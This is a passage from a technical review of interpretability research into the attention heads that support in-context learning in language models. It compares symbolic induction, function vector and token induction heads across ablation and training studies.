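Retrieval heads fit the proposal well, since their queries represent roles and their values represent words. The values and outputs of symbol abstraction heads also fit, but the evidence for their queries and keys is less clear. Both should represent words for the head to detect a repetition, yet the keys correlated more with roles. The head could still match by word, because a few directions in the keys could determine which words match while contributing little to the overall similarity.

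The missing entries for symbolic induction heads required a separate test. A token induction head finds its target by the token that came before it, so a symbolic version might look for the *role* that came before, or for the same position in earlier lines. ABA and ABB cannot distinguish these possibilities, so Yang and colleagues used the four-word rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The queries and keys correlated more with position (0.63 and 0.73) than with the preceding role (0.33 and 0.29). Symbolic induction heads therefore seem to find what role earlier lines had in the position that comes next, rather than matching the preceding role as a direct analogue of token induction heads would.

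Yang and colleagues also trained a linear decoder, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, to tell A from B using the heads' outputs. On prompts that shared no words with the training prompts, it was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads, compared with 50% for guessing. Some part of these outputs must therefore represent roles in much the same way for different words.

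This representation was also more accurate when the model answered correctly. In symbolic induction heads, the correlation with roles was 0.63 for correct answers and 0.49 for errors. The difference was smaller in symbol abstraction heads (0.52 against 0.47) but still significant.

### Removing the heads

To test whether the model depends on these heads, Yang and colleagues ablated them one after another, in descending order of mediation score, and tracked the probability of the right answer on 40 new prompts. They did this separately for each kind of head.

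When Yang and colleagues removed the high-scoring heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. In two controls, this happened only after they had removed almost all the heads in the model. In the first, they replaced each high-scoring head on the removal list with the lowest-scoring head in the same layer, in case damage to certain layers was enough to disrupt the model. In the second, they removed heads at random and averaged the results over ten runs.

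This is strong evidence that the rule task depends on all three groups of heads. But the ablations measured performance only on ABA and ABB, so they don't show that the heads are specific to abstract rules. Ablating heads that matter for many tasks could produce the same result.

### Letter strings and verbal analogies

Once the model has identified the role, ABA and ABB require only copying. Yang and colleagues also tested two tasks in which the model must change the retrieved item or find a related word.

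In letter-string analogies, a "successor" problem replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, as in "[i j k] [i j l]". A "predecessor" problem replaces the first letter with the one before it, as in "[j k l] [i k l]". Given two examples, Llama-3.1 70B solved 99.2% of successor problems and 82.0% of predecessor problems.

The second brackets in these two examples share their first and last letters, but the letters have different relations to the first brackets, so Yang and colleagues could patch the relation while keeping the letters fixed, as in the role pair for ABA and ABB. They found the same order of stages. The MLPs had most of their effect after retrieval heads appeared, which suggests that the model first fetches a letter and then moves it forward or back in the alphabet.

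The verbal analogies used synonyms and antonyms. For instance, "idle" completes "lazy :" when the examples are synonyms and "energetic :" when they are antonyms. The model preferred the correct answer over the answer for the other relation in 77.0% of synonym problems and 88.4% of antonym problems. The three kinds of head again appeared in early, middle and late layers.

However, the heads involved were not always the same. The table shows how heads' mediation scores correlate, first between the two relations in each task and then between different tasks.

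| Comparison | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Successor and predecessor | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Synonym and antonym | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| Rules and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Letter strings and verbal analogies | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Verbal analogies and rules | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that the tasks share a strategy but that individual heads partly specialise. The low correlations for symbol abstraction heads make sense if different heads detect different relations, since detecting a repeated word is different from detecting a pair of opposites. The change in retrieval heads is harder to explain, because they are supposed to perform the same function in every task.

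The correlation of −0.63 may arise partly because the two prompts in each verbal pair end with different words, such as "lazy" and "energetic". A patch at the final colon can therefore transfer the last word's meaning as well as the relation. If a head simply promotes words related to the last word, moving its output from the "lazy" prompt to the "energetic" one would promote "idle", which counts against it. Moving it the other way would promote "active", which counts in its favour. Such heads would produce a negative correlation without representing either relation, so the verbal analogies are weaker evidence for symbolic induction heads than ABA and ABB.

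### A replication with different numbers of examples

Yang and colleagues also found all three kinds of head in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and the smaller Llama-3.1, but found no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads in GPT-2. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, the independent researcher Wessel (2026) repeated the patching analysis in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. The three stages were visible in each model even with a single example, although Gemma completed only 17% of ABA prompts correctly with one example, compared with 99% with ten.

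In Gemma, four of the top five symbolic induction heads were the same whether the prompt had one, two, four or ten examples. The strongest head's score on ABB rose from 0.9 to 7.4. Qwen's ranking was less stable. Only one head stayed in the top five, although the lists overlapped more when Wessel compared the top ten.

Wessel then recorded the heads' outputs on prompts with ten examples and inserted them into prompts with none, such as "chair ^ apple ^". Without the inserted outputs, Gemma followed the ABA rule on 1% of these prompts and the ABB rule on 8%. Inserting outputs from seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads raised these rates to 56% and 73%. Given the same two words, Gemma answered "chair" or "apple" depending on whether the outputs came from ABA or ABB examples. Wessel concluded that the circuit already exists in the weights and that examples strengthen the signal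 passing through it.

Part of this result could be simple answer transfer. The ten-example prompts ended with the same two words, so the retrieval heads' outputs could already contain the answer. Wessel argues against this because patching only the retrieval heads raised Gemma's ABA accuracy to just 18%, but the same patch raised accuracy to between 43% and 60% in four of the other five combinations of model and rule.

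Patching only the symbolic induction heads, with outputs from a prompt that uses completely different words, avoids the problem because a head that copied a word would supply the wrong one. The table shows accuracy on ABA prompts with one example after patching in outputs recorded on prompts with ten examples.

| Model | No patch | Patch from same words | Patch from different words |
|---|---|---|---|
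| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In Llama, the words made no difference. The patch from different words kept 69% of the gain in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, so the heads in those two models seem to carry both a general rule and something tied to particular words. With no examples in the prompt, the patch from different words still raised Llama's ABA accuracy from 2.5% to 38.5%. It raised Qwen's ABA accuracy only from 0% to 1%, but raised Qwen's ABB accuracy from 2.5% to 26.5%.

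Wessel also tested letter-string analogies in Gemma. The leading symbolic induction head and the leading retrieval head were the same as for ABA and ABB, but the symbol abstraction heads differed. Symbol abstraction heads also overlapped least in Yang and colleagues' correlations between these two tasks.

### Whether the circuit is symbolic

Yang and colleagues call the circuit symbolic because it has two properties, invariance and indirection. Invariance means that the model represents a role in the same way whichever word fills it. Indirection means that the model uses the role to find a word stored elsewhere, as a pointer in a computer program gives the location of a value. They see the circuit as evidence against the view that language models only imitate statistical patterns in their training data.

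The evidence for invariance is good but incomplete. The outputs of symbol abstraction heads are still more similar when the words match, whereas a variable in a computer program keeps no trace of the values it has held. This extra information about words would not matter if later heads ignored it. The decoder shows that they could, and the retrieval heads' queries suggest that they mostly do, since the queries correlated at 0.57 with roles and 0.06 with words. Wessel's results for Gemma and Qwen suggest that the separation between roles and words is less complete in some smaller models. Yang and colleagues leave open whether language models implement symbolic processes exactly or only approximate them.

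The retrieval heads also provide direct evidence for a pointer, since they receive a role and return a word. But it is less clear that the pointer represents a *role*. In ABA and ABB, the first word in a line always has role A and the second always has role B, so the model could just record "copy the first word" or "copy the second word". Wessel likewise describes the task as essentially a table with three columns and a copying operation. Copying by position would still be indirection, but it would require less abstraction than a variable that can appear anywhere.

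Longer rules could separate the two explanations. In ABAB, the last word has role B and repeats the second word. If a patch from an ABAB prompt into an AABA prompt transfers role B, the model should answer with the third word, which has role B in AABA. If the patch transfers "copy the second word", the answer should not change, because the second word in AABA has role A, as does the correct answer. Yang and colleagues used four-word rules to test how symbolic induction heads choose where to attend, but did not test what kind of pointer these heads write.

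Other work suggests that models can use several kinds of pointer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three mechanisms that models use to retrieve a word that the prompt has linked to another. A positional mechanism finds the right group of words by its place in the list, a lexical one finds the group that contains the word in the question, and a reflexive one uses a pointer that comes from the answer word itself and leads back to it. The evidence for a purely positional mechanism weakens as the number of groups grows, so results from a line with only two candidate words may not hold for longer prompts.

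The circuit may also depend on how the prompt presents the rule. Symbolic induction scores correlate strongly with function vector (FV) scores (r = 0.86), and Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation are nearly perpendicular in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They did not test ABA or ABB, so their result doesn't show that symbolic induction heads are also sensitive to format. But Yang and colleagues presented these rules in only one layout, so their experiments tested whether the circuit is invariant to the words, not to the format.

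McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, provide evidence from a wider range of tasks. They tested whether a network's vectors have the form of a tensor product representation, a scheme from cognitive science that combines each item with its role:

representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f is the vector for an item, r is the vector for its role, and W and b convert the result to the network's own coordinates. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r. For example, let "chair" be (1, 2) and "apple" be (3, 1), with roles A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). If "chair" has role A and "apple" has role B, the two products add up to a table whose columns are (1, 2) and (3, 1). Swapping the roles swaps the columns. Adding the two word vectors without their roles would give (4, 3) in both cases, which doesn't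 show which word has which role.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to vectors from seven language models, then replaced the original vectors with the fitted ones. The models' behaviour was largely unchanged. The equation also worked for combinations of word and role it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as a subject when it had appeared only in other roles. The researchers could also edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that a network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. These results support the idea that roles and words are separable in many tasks. However, they concern how networks store a structure, while the three-stage circuit concerns how a model works out a rule and applies it.

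A different objection comes from content effects, in which a problem's subject matter influences a judgement that should depend only on its form. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models whether short arguments were logically valid. One invalid argument was "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines". The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The table shows the models' accuracy without step-by-step reasoning.

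| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 97% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 61% | 61% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 68% | 91% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98% | 97% |

Both models did worse when the truth of the conclusion pointed to the wrong answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues found a likely cause in the models' activations. The direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" was similar to the one that separates "true" from "false", with an average cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64. Adding the truth direction to the activations could also change a model's judgement of validity.

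A system that handled only abstract symbols would not make these errors. But the errors don't rule out a symbolic circuit for ABA, because judging an argument is a different task and may use other mechanisms. The ABA experiments can't show whether the circuit is purely symbolic either, since they use random words, which give content little chance to interfere. People show content effects too, so the errors alone don't distinguish models from human reasoners. When Bertolazzi and colleagues let the models reason step by step, the gap between helpful and misleading content fell from 35 to 10 percentage points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to 1 in Qwen3-14B.

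Part of the dispute is over what "symbolic" describes. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, distinguish the problem a system solves from the steps it uses to solve it. Language, code and mathematics are symbolic systems, so a network trained on them may behave symbolically just because it approximates them well. Good performance on ABA prompts is therefore weak evidence about the steps inside the model. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Taylor Webb, an author of the circuit paper, call for evidence about mechanisms. They also warn that known circuits often fail when the wording changes slightly.

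The three-stage circuit is evidence of this kind, and it supports calling the model's steps approximately symbolic on the ABA and ABB rules. But it may not be the only way to apply such rules. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found symbol abstraction heads in small transformers trained from scratch. However, these networks then used a rotation of the residual stream instead of symbolic induction and retrieval heads.

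## Whether these are the same heads under different names

Each kind of head described so far has its own test, and one head can pass several of them. A head that predicts role A in an ABA pattern might also contribute to function vectors or copy repeated random tokens, in which case some of these names would refer to the same mechanism. Researchers have checked for this overlap by correlating the scores from two tests across all the heads in a model, or by counting the heads that rank near the top on both.

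| Kinds of head | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic induction and FV (final position) | Llama-3.1 70B | r = 0.86 |
| Symbolic induction and FV (end of each example) | Llama-3.1 70B | r = 0.06 |
| Symbol abstraction and FV (end of each example) | Llama-3.1 70B | r = 0.47 |
| Symbol abstraction and FV (final position) | Llama-3.1 70B | r = 0.06 |
| Symbolic induction and token induction | Llama-3.1 70B | r = 0.11 |
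| FV and token induction | 12 models, 70 million to 7 billion parameters | No shared heads in the top 2% in seven models, 5–15% shared in the other five |
| Concept induction and FV | Four models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Weak positive correlations; same top head in both Llama models |
| Concept induction and token induction | The same four models | Negative correlation in three, none in Llama-3-8b |

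Squaring the correlation r between two scores gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. That share is about 74% for a correlation of 0.86, 22% for 0.47 and 1% for 0.11.

### Symbolic induction heads and FV heads

The strongest match is between symbolic induction heads and FV heads. Yang and colleagues measured this match and conclude that the two are "essentially the same set of attention heads". Both are in middle layers and attend mainly to the last item of each example. Feucht and colleagues accept this conclusion and describe symbolic induction heads as FV heads under another name.

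However, the two scores come from very similar tests. Yang and colleagues computed the FV scores only on ABA and ABB prompts, 50 of each, and patched the heads at the final "^", where they had also measured symbolic induction. The symbolic induction test moves a head's output from an ABB prompt to an ABA prompt, while the FV test moves its average output from correct prompts to prompts with shuffled answers. A head that brings the rule to the final position should score high on both.

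The correlation could still have been lower. Suppose a head only signals that the answer is one of the two words in the unfinished line. This would help on a shuffled prompt, so the head would get a high FV score. But its output would be the same under ABA and ABB, so its symbolic induction score would be zero. The high correlation suggests that most of the effective heads carry the specific rule, not just a general hint like this.

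The match between symbolic induction heads and function vector (FV) heads doesn't show that the same heads carry tasks such as "antonym" or "capital city". Todd and colleagues averaged their FV scores over many such tasks, while Yang and colleagues used two abstract rules. Symbolic induction scores on those rules correlated at only 0.36 with scores on verbal analogies, so the match may be much weaker for function vectors in general.

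When Yang and colleagues patched at the third word of each example instead of the final "^", FV scores correlated with symbol abstraction scores and no longer with symbolic induction scores. They infer that symbol abstraction heads compute a function vector for each example and that symbolic induction heads then combine these vectors. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a weighted sum of single-example vectors closely matches the full function vector. But the correlation with symbol abstraction was 0.47, which leaves most of the variation in FV scores unexplained, so other heads probably contribute at the example level too.

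The scores for the three stages of the circuit (symbol abstraction, symbolic induction and retrieval) were largely unrelated, so the stages use different heads, as the proposal requires.

### FV heads and token induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared FV heads with token induction heads and found little or no overlap between the top heads of each type. Yet in most models, the top FV heads scored higher on the induction test than 90–95% of all heads, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the FV test.

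These results are compatible. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% contains about 20. A head at the 90th to 95th percentile ranks between about 50th and 100th, high but well outside that group. An overlap of 5–15% would mean one to three shared heads out of 20, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. In four of the twelve models, the top 2% contains at most three heads, so finding no overlap there is only weak evidence that the heads are different.

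Percentiles can also make a modest score look high. If most heads have an induction score near zero, a head with a score of 0.1 might outrank 92% of them while attending far less to the right token than a head with a score of 0.9. This may partly explain why Yang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 with symbolic induction, although they also used a different model and different tasks.

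*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) says Yin and Steinhardt found a strong overlap. The overlap is strong in the percentiles but not in the top 2%. The paper itself separates heads that recognise which labels a task uses from heads that help choose the right label for the query. Induction heads overlapped more with the first group. When the task is to label reviews "positive" or "negative", they would mainly help the model recognise that the answer must be one of those two words.

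### Other heads that carry a task

Some heads carry information about a task without ranking among the top FV heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition ("1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5"). It identifies heads that write "+1" into the residual stream at the equals sign, each supplying a different part of the function. None of them were FV heads in Llama 2 7B. Most of the lexical task heads that Yang and colleagues found were not FV heads either.

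Different heads may still use the same mechanism. The standard function vector (FV) ranking averages over many tasks, so a head that does an FV head's job only for arithmetic could rank low. Two heads that work in exactly the same way, one for arithmetic and one for antonyms, might therefore never appear on the same list.

The heads behind Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors more clearly play a different role from FV heads. (Despite the name, these aren't the concept induction heads that copy words.) Opiełka and colleagues ranked FV heads by their effect on the answer, and concept-vector heads by their consistency across formats. The two kinds occur in similar layers, but their top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 70B, even the top-100 lists shared only six, compared with about two expected by chance.

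### One head at the top of two lists

In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the head with the highest concept copying score also had by far the highest FV score. In Llama-2-7b, this head's concept copying score was also much higher than any other head's.

Such an outlier can produce much of a correlation by itself. Suppose a model has 100 heads. On two tests, 99 of them have unrelated scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the last head scores 10 on both. The correlation across all 100 heads is then

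r = (100/100 − 0.1²) / (199/100 − 0.1²) = 0.99 / 1.98 = 0.5

Without the last head, it is zero. Feucht and colleagues found significant correlations between FV and concept copying scores in all four models, but the strongest were in the two Llama models, which had these outliers. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of head are generally related.

The shared head is also hard to interpret, because it might carry both the task and the word's meaning, or a single kind of information that helps on both tests. Correlating scores can't distinguish these possibilities, since a score measures only the size of a head's effect, not the information behind it.

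### Swapping the language or the meaning

Feucht and colleagues tested more directly what the heads' outputs contain by patching them between translation prompts. One prompt might ask for the French word "chien" ("dog") in English, while another asks for the German word "Apfel" ("apple") in Russian. The table shows the results expected after patching from the first prompt into the second if FV heads carry the task and concept heads carry the word.

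| Heads patched | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| None | "apple" in Russian |
| Concept induction heads | "dog" in Russian |
| FV heads | "apple" in English |

The results in Llama-2-7b broadly followed this pattern, so the two groups have different effects even though they share their top head. Since that head is included whenever the highest-ranked heads are selected from either list, the difference must come from the other heads or from how they combine with it. This is better evidence of separate roles than a weak correlation, because the patches change different parts of the answer. It also explains why translation gets worse when either group is disabled, because the model needs both the word to translate and the task to perform on it.

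The contrast is less clear across language pairs. Patching FV heads from Spanish–Italian prompts into Japanese–Chinese ones did not switch the answer to Italian, though concept patching worked well there. FV patching worked best from French–English to German–Russian, where concept patching was least effective. That successful switch was into English, the main language of the models' training data. The FV patch might partly work by weakening the instruction to answer in Russian, after which the model falls back on English. A reliable switch into a less common language would rule this out.

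### How the heads develop during training

Comparing only finished models can also miss a shared history. Yin and Steinhardt followed the heads of seven Pythia models through eight saved checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (roughly 2 billion of about 300 billion training tokens), and FV heads at around step 16,000 (roughly 34 billion tokens). Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form at close to the same point, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

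Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while FV scores kept increasing slowly until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before FV heads appeared, and continued to rise, as FV scores did.

Many heads that ended up with high FV scores had started as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads, but these scores declined as their FV scores grew. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. Heads that finished as strong induction heads had low FV scores at all eight checkpoints, but the study could have missed short-lived changes between checkpoints.

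Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same order in new models built on a 3-billion-parameter design. One of these models grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers, after which the copies trained independently. Ten of the final model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that already had high induction scores in the four-layer model. Early induction heads can therefore keep their function through a long period of further training, so they need not become FV heads. Six of the twelve strongest FV heads also descended from two ancestors.

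Concept induction heads may have a similar history. In OLMo-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues found that some of the top concept heads had high token copying scores before they became concept heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for FV heads, since it comes from the training histories of a few top heads in two models.

### A stepping stone or a mixture

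Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about why induction heads turn into FV heads. The first is that models learn to copy early because copying is simple, and some of the copying heads then develop into FV heads, which are more useful for few-shot tasks. The second is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism, and their induction scores fall because they divide their attention between the two, even though they still perform induction.

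The order of events in training supports the idea that induction heads are a stepping stone to FV heads, because induction comes first and heads change from induction to FV but not the reverse. FV heads also sit in slightly deeper layers, as one might expect of a more complex computation. In the larger trained models, disabling induction heads with low FV scores has little effect on few-shot accuracy, so these heads may have become less important once FV heads existed.

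But some FV heads had low induction scores at every checkpoint. These heads didn't start as induction heads, though separate induction heads could have helped them form. The early rise in few-shot accuracy is also ambiguous, because some of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks have their answers in the prompt. Copying could improve accuracy on these tasks without helping the model develop anything more abstract.

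The mixture conjecture explains more simply why FV heads in fully trained models still score fairly high on the induction test. Yin and Steinhardt's main objection is that few-shot accuracy falls substantially when they disable FV heads that lack significant induction scores. If FV heads needed induction to work, disabling these heads should reduce accuracy less.

This objection depends on how the heads were selected. The test excluded only the top 2% of heads by induction score, so an FV head at the 92nd percentile would still count as having no significant induction. Some of the heads tested may therefore have been mixtures of the two types. But most heads have very low induction scores, so even a head at the 92nd percentile might do little copying. Repeating the test with only FV heads whose induction scores are close to zero would be more informative.

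Both conjectures can also be true, because a head could pass through a mixed stage before it stops performing induction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop. If FV heads appeared at the usual time and worked as well as before, that would count against both conjectures. If they appeared late or not at all, that would support a role for induction, but it would not show which conjecture is right, since a head that combines induction with something else would also lose one of its parts.

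## Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

In fully trained models, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and FV heads separately and measured how much few-shot accuracy fell. Accuracy depended mainly on FV heads, especially in larger models. Earlier studies had reported large losses from removing induction heads but did not check whether some of those heads were also FV heads.

### Removing heads from twelve models

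The study covered seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In each model, Yin and Steinhardt ranked the heads by induction score and by FV score, then removed the top 1% to 20% of one ranking. As a baseline, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. They removed heads by mean ablation, but the findings also held when they replaced a head's output with zeros or with another head's output.

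They used 37 of Todd and colleagues' tasks, 26 to compute the FV scores and 11 for testing. They then added four variations, such as capitalising a word's second letter, and four tasks that involve linking items to their attributes, for a total of 19 test tasks.

In the first round, removing FV heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads did. The effects of removing FV heads and induction heads became more similar as more heads were removed.

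This comparison is misleading because FV heads also tend to rank fairly high by induction score. In Pythia 6.9B, removing the top 10% of heads by induction score, about 100 heads, would also remove a typical FV head, and the resulting loss of accuracy would look like an effect of induction.

Yin and Steinhardt's solution was "ablation with exclusion". When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by FV score and removed the next-ranked head instead. When removing FV heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score.

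### Results by model size

The table summarises the results with exclusion.

| Model size | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | Both kinds of head have similar effects | Neither kind matters much more than random heads |
| Intermediate sizes | FV heads matter more, and the gap grows with size | Induction heads matter more from about 345 million |
| Above 1 billion | FV heads matter much more; induction heads matter about as much as random ones | Induction heads still matter more, but the gap narrows with size |

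Yin and Steinhardt plot the accuracies as curves, so the values here are approximate. With no heads removed, average accuracy was roughly 10–15% at 70 million parameters, 25–30% at 160 million, and around 50% in Pythia 1B and 6.9B. Removing FV heads with exclusion reduced Pythia 6.9B's accuracy to about 20% or lower.

The result for the smallest model is hard to interpret because the model could hardly do some of the tasks even with all its heads. It translated no English words into German and at most 1% of French words into English, so removing heads could not make it much worse at either. It also has only 48 heads, so the top 2% is a single head. Its highest FV score was below 0.01, compared with about 0.12 in Pythia 1B, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for FV heads to form. The two effects may therefore be similar at this size because neither ranking identifies heads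 that matter for these tasks.

The growing gap in larger models is more informative, but the FV scores don't show the same trend. They were highest in Pythia 1B and 1.4B and quite low in Llama 2 7B. Individual scores could fall if larger models spread a task over more heads, but Yin and Steinhardt did not test this. They suggest instead that the scores depend partly on the size of each head's vectors, which are unusually large in Pythia 1B.

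### Why token-loss difference gives the opposite ranking

Yin and Steinhardt also measured token-loss difference on 10,000 ordinary texts. In models with more than about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing FV heads did, which is the reverse of the few-shot result.

This is partly because the measure subtracts one loss from another. The table uses invented numbers to show how a large effect can disappear.

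| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.39 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Without FV heads | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 1.44 | 1.14 | 0.30 |

Here, removing FV heads worsens predictions at both positions more than removing induction heads does. But it raises both losses by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at 0.40.

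Kapl and colleagues found a similar pattern in an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. When they removed 9% of its heads by FV score, the damage largely levelled off after the early tokens, whereas removing 9% by induction score caused damage that kept growing with position. FV heads still mattered more for predicting late tokens in this model, even though removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. FV heads are useful in ordinary text too, but token-loss difference doesn't measure most of their contribution.

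Olsson and colleagues had seen a related effect in their small models, where removing most of the *other* heads increased the token-loss difference. They suggested that some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of language and from the context. If removing a head makes the model worse at predicting from general knowledge, the context can improve its predictions more.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the apparent conflict with the 2022 hypothesis mainly to the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference, and in most of Yin and Steinhardt's models these heads affect it more than FV heads do. Neither the proposal nor this result implies that induction heads drive few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt also point to the overlap between the two kinds of head and to earlier work's focus on small models.

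The two studies don't agree completely, though. Small models had provided the best evidence for the 2022 hypothesis, but in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, removing induction heads affected token-loss difference no more than removing random heads. This could be because the earlier evidence came mostly from models without MLPs, because Olsson and colleagues held the other heads' attention patterns fixed during the ablations, or both.

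### The case for induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2, which is larger than any model in Yin and Steinhardt's study. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores. As a control, they removed random heads from the same layers, to rule out that removing any heads from those layers would do the same damage.

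Most of their tasks labelled patterns with the arbitrary words "Foo" and "Bar". In the repetition task, "X H X H" is "Foo" and a random string such as "Z E W F" is "Bar". In the word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The table gives accuracies with ten examples in the prompt; guessing would give about 50%. The fourth column shows the effect of blocking only part of the induction heads' attention.

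| Model and task | All heads | 3% of heads removed, by induction score | Induction attention blocked in those heads | 3% of heads removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

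They also tested existing language tasks, measuring how much ten examples raised accuracy above zero-shot. On a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads with the highest induction scores cut this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. The exception was a hate-speech task, where removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

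Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude FV heads from their ablations, and Yin and Steinhardt argue that this explains such results, though it may not explain all of them. Three per cent of Llama-3-8B's heads is about 31, and a typical FV head's induction score would be too low to place it among them. A few heads could still rank near the top on both measures and have a large effect, but the overlap is a smaller problem here than when 10% or 20% of the heads are ablated.

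The choice of tasks may matter just as much. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" both appear in the prompt, so a head can solve the task by finding a similar example and copying its label. Olsson and colleagues observed a head that attended to examples of the same category in this way. Yin and Steinhardt's average includes tasks such as translation, where copying cannot supply the answer. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* found that induction heads overlap with the heads that recognise which labels a task uses. Running Crosbie and Shutova's tasks with exclusion would show how much of the effect comes from induction itself.

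The blocking experiment also leaves open whether the selected heads work through induction. Crosbie and Shutova prevented these heads from attending to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one, including the labels of earlier examples. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it reduced accuracy more, so they concluded that the heads work through induction. But FV heads also attend from the final token to the example outputs, and blocking that attention would disable them too. The experiment therefore shows only that the selected heads need to read the labels.

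An earlier study provides evidence from a much larger model. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, examined OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They scored each head on 14 tasks by estimating how sensitive the model's loss was to the head's output:

importance of h = average of |output of h · gradient of the loss with respect to that output|

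They then removed heads from least to most important. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% were gone. Some of the important heads also scored highly on tests of matching and copying.

Bansal and colleagues took this overlap as support for the 2022 hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than an ablation of the induction heads. FV heads tend to have high induction scores, so the overlap could appear even if the important heads mattered because of their FV role. Bansal and colleagues could not check this because their study predates function vectors. Many of their tasks, such as choosing a sensible ending for a passage, can also be done without examples, so a head could be important because it helps the model understand the question rather than learn from the prompt.

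### Training a model to copy more or less

Another way to test the role of copying is to change a model's training. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and trained some of them on extra copying sequences, each made of 20 random tokens repeated once. At first, there was a 50% chance of adding such a sequence before each ordinary text, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end of training. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation, so the copying sequences replaced some ordinary text.

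In the two smaller sizes, models given copying practice had induction heads in earlier layers but showed no clear improvement in few-shot accuracy. At 0.5 billion parameters, the model trained on forward copying averaged 23.9% on 14 standard benchmarks, compared with 23.6% for the ordinary model. At 1 billion, the ordinary model was clearly better on 19 tasks in the style of Todd and colleagues.

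Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening the signs of a mechanism doesn't necessarily make the mechanism useful. The results from the smaller models support this, but those at 1 billion parameters fit it less well, because there the ordinary model had both higher early peaks in its induction scores and better accuracy on those tasks. It also predicted ordinary text better, with a perplexity of 14.1 compared with 14.9 for the models with copying practice (lower is better). It may simply have benefited from seeing more ordinary text.

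They also removed the top 2% of heads in each layer by induction score. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the 19 tasks, compared with removing the same number of random heads.

| Parameters | Ordinary model: induction | Ordinary model: random | Copy-trained model: induction | Copy-trained model: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
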